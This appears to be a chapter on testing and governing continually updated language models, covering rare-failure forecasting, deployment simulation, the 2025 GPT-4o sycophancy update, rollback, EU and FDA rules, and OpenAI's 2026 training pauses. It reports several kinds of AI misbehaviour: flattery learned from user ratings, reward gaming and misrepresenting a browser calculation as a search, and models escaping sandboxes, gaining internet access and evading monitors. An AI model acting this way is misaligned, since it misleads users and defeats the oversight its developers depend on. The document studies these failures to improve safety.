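A system can also pass every test because of how the tests were generated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that the results of different tests may be correlated, or that the test generator may never produce the inputs that cause failure. A million runs made from 1,000 templates with small changes of wording may provide little more evidence than 1,000 runs if failures depend on the template. More runs of the same kind won't remove that doubt, so the assessor needs other evidence.

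The three million runs came from the old policy, so after a weight update the formula gives no bound for the new one. An engineer may have good reason to believe that a small update barely changed the failure rate, but this is an extra assumption that needs testing. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that any claim of reliability state the version tested, the conditions of use and the changes that call for a new assessment. It counts the system prompt, sampling settings, filters and request routing as part of what was tested, along with the weights.

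Industrial safety engineers have a similar rule for reusing a product based on its past record. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a recommendation for the two most demanding safety levels of a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience and documentation of even minor changes. A checkpoint that lasts five hours could accumulate a million hours of operation if 200,000 copies ran at once, but it would still fall short of two years of experience.

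### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from each run if they record how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's sampled answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and testers can find this from the model's token probabilities without drawing a million samples.

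Their method looks at how the riskiest query gets riskier as the number of queries grows. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores plotted against the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger set of queries. As a made-up example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The line predicts that it will shrink by a quarter again with every tenfold increase, to 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 queries and about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400, for 100,000.

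Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake because they make the model look safer than it is.

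They also forecast the chance that at least one of many sampled answers will be harmful, which grows with the number of answers just as pass@k grows with k. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. This risk comes from random sampling. If the most probable answer to every query is a refusal, a model that always gave its most probable answer would refuse all 10,000.

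Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried. They used real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. If deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the small test set lacks, a line fitted to the other prompts doesn't describe it, and a better fitting method can't fix that.

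They change the model instead. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and trained the model so that forecasts from the test set to the deployment set had less error. In a game where a model must not reveal a password, the squared error on new tasks fell by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, the improvement for a small Qwen model was typically closer to a factor of three. The training requires the large set to contain the rare kinds of input, so it can't prepare a model for inputs nobody has collected. A later update could also distort the tail of the distribution again.

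Another approach makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make it unsafe, samples answers from this unsafe version, and weights each harmful answer by how much less likely it is under the original model. If 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and their average weight is 1/2,000, the original model's rate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The paper estimates probabilities of this size from 500 samples, while 500 ordinary samples would have about a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

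Reweighting is an old statistical method, and Wu and Hilton (2024) found in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that it worked better than extrapolation on small models when they searched for inputs that trigger a rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, such a search often finds no trigger, so the estimate is zero. That paper breaks the event into stages instead. If six stages each have a one-in-ten chance given the one before, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance, and testers can measure each stage with a modest number of samples.

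*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve models use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied widely with the model and the mix of prompts, so an estimate for one system doesn't carry over to another.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI has tested a method called deployment simulation to predict the more common failures before each release (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). OpenAI takes recent conversations with the current model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share that contain misbehaviour is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

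In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed substantially, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

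For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tested a simpler forecast, which assumed that every behaviour would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. Simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate mainly when behaviour had changed a lot, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the true rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. If the tools had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues also found that behaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment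 than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of that.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. All the evidence comes from the company's own models and graders, although it finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results.

### How an update made GPT-4o flattering

OpenAI was not yet using this method when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward to the reinforcement learning based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

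Before the launch, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test, which gives two versions to different people and compares their reactions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

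The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In a fuller account in May, it added that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called that an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment separating the effects of the different changes.

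The A/B test couldn't have helped much, because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the test. To detect the problem, OpenAI needed a measurement that didn't depend on users' immediate approval, and the closest thing it had was the expert testers' unease.

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are more optimistic about real users. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people with work to do will notice the cheating, so each exploit becomes something like a bug report. That is plausible for code, which soon fails to run if it's wrong, but less so for flattery, because users who enjoy it have no reason to report it.

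### Controls on updates and actions

Saving every version and logging the seeds can help engineers work out what a system did, but not what it will do next. They can replay a harmful answer only if they still have the weights that produced it. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a developer would have to keep about 1,750 sets of weights a year and record which set handled each request. Customers can benefit too if the developer lets them stay on a fixed version until they have tested the next one.

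*Limits on each update* help keep ordinary behaviour from gradually drifting away from what people tested. Clipping and KL penalties, described earlier, are two such limits, and they can also reduce forgetting. They protect much less against rare failures, which can become far more common while the KL divergence hardly changes. Small updates also add up. The earlier exploit that grew by 20% a round became dominant after 35 rounds, which could take about a week on Composer's schedule. Even faster growth is possible under GRPO, because its clipping removes the incentive for a larger change but doesn't prevent one.

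Tests before release are the main defence against anticipated, fairly common faults. Cursor runs each Composer checkpoint through a set of tests and deploys it only if nothing has become significantly worse. But frequent updates create more chances for a harmful one to get past the tests. Suppose one update in a hundred is harmful and the tests catch 95% of the harmful ones. Among 1,750 updates a year, about 17 would be harmful, and about one of those would reach users.

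Some faults appear only when real people use the system, and a *gradual rollout* limits how many of them are affected. It works best for faults that show up quickly and often. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a first stage of 10,000. The new version of GPT-4o reached everyone within two days, before OpenAI had recognised the problem. The developer also has to monitor the right behaviour. Composer learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward.

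*Rollback*, or returning to an earlier version, can be used even when nobody foresaw the fault. It restores behaviour that people already know, provided the old weights, prompts and software are still available. It can't recall an email or undo advice that someone has acted on. In a system that trains on its own use, the bad version may also have affected the training data. GPT-4o's rollback took about a day, and Composer could go through nearly five updates in that time, each trained on people's reactions to the one before. If the data is affected, the developer has to discard it as well as the weights.

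Limits on what the system may do can contain harm from actions that nobody predicted. A bank could let an agent pay only suppliers on a list, up to £500 a day in total, and require a person to approve anything more. Whatever the agent learns, it can't lose more than £500 a day without approval, and the bank can know this without examining the agent's weights. The limit also makes the agent less useful, because a sensible payment of £600 has to wait for approval. The bank is protected only while the software that enforces the limit works, and a capable agent may find a way around it.

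### Legal rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for systems that keep learning after they reach the market. The rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and to safety-related AI in products such as medical devices. They don't normally cover coding assistants or general chatbots.

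Article 15 covers *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a hiring system rejects most applicants from one town and then retrains on the records of people the company hired. The new data contain few successful employees from that town, so the next version is more likely to reject applicants from there. Providers must design the system to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loops that remain.

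Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The provider must also explain how the system will continue to meet the requirements.

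These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Since a law change in December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. Under FDA guidance, a plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A company whose software detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release the result only if it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a separate set of test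 images. A plan can cover updates that the software makes automatically, but it can't cover turning the stroke detector into a tool for diagnosing tumours.

Both systems approve a range of changes instead of a single set of weights. This works well when the manufacturer can say beforehand what training may change and how to measure it, but less well for side effects that nobody listed. If OpenAI had needed such a plan for its GPT-4o update, the plan would probably have described the intended changes, such as better use of feedback and fresher data. The update could have passed every test in that plan and still flattered people.

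### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice took the more drastic step of stopping training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said it had halted deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

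The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI also stopped using its most capable models internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers that were supposed to separate them. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company now bars internet access for this training.

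OpenAI gave containment as its reason for resuming training. It said the exercise had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. But the exercise tested containment only with the agents OpenAI had at the time, and the training that followed was meant to produce more capable ones. OpenAI did not claim it could now predict what further reinforcement learning would teach them.

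Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.
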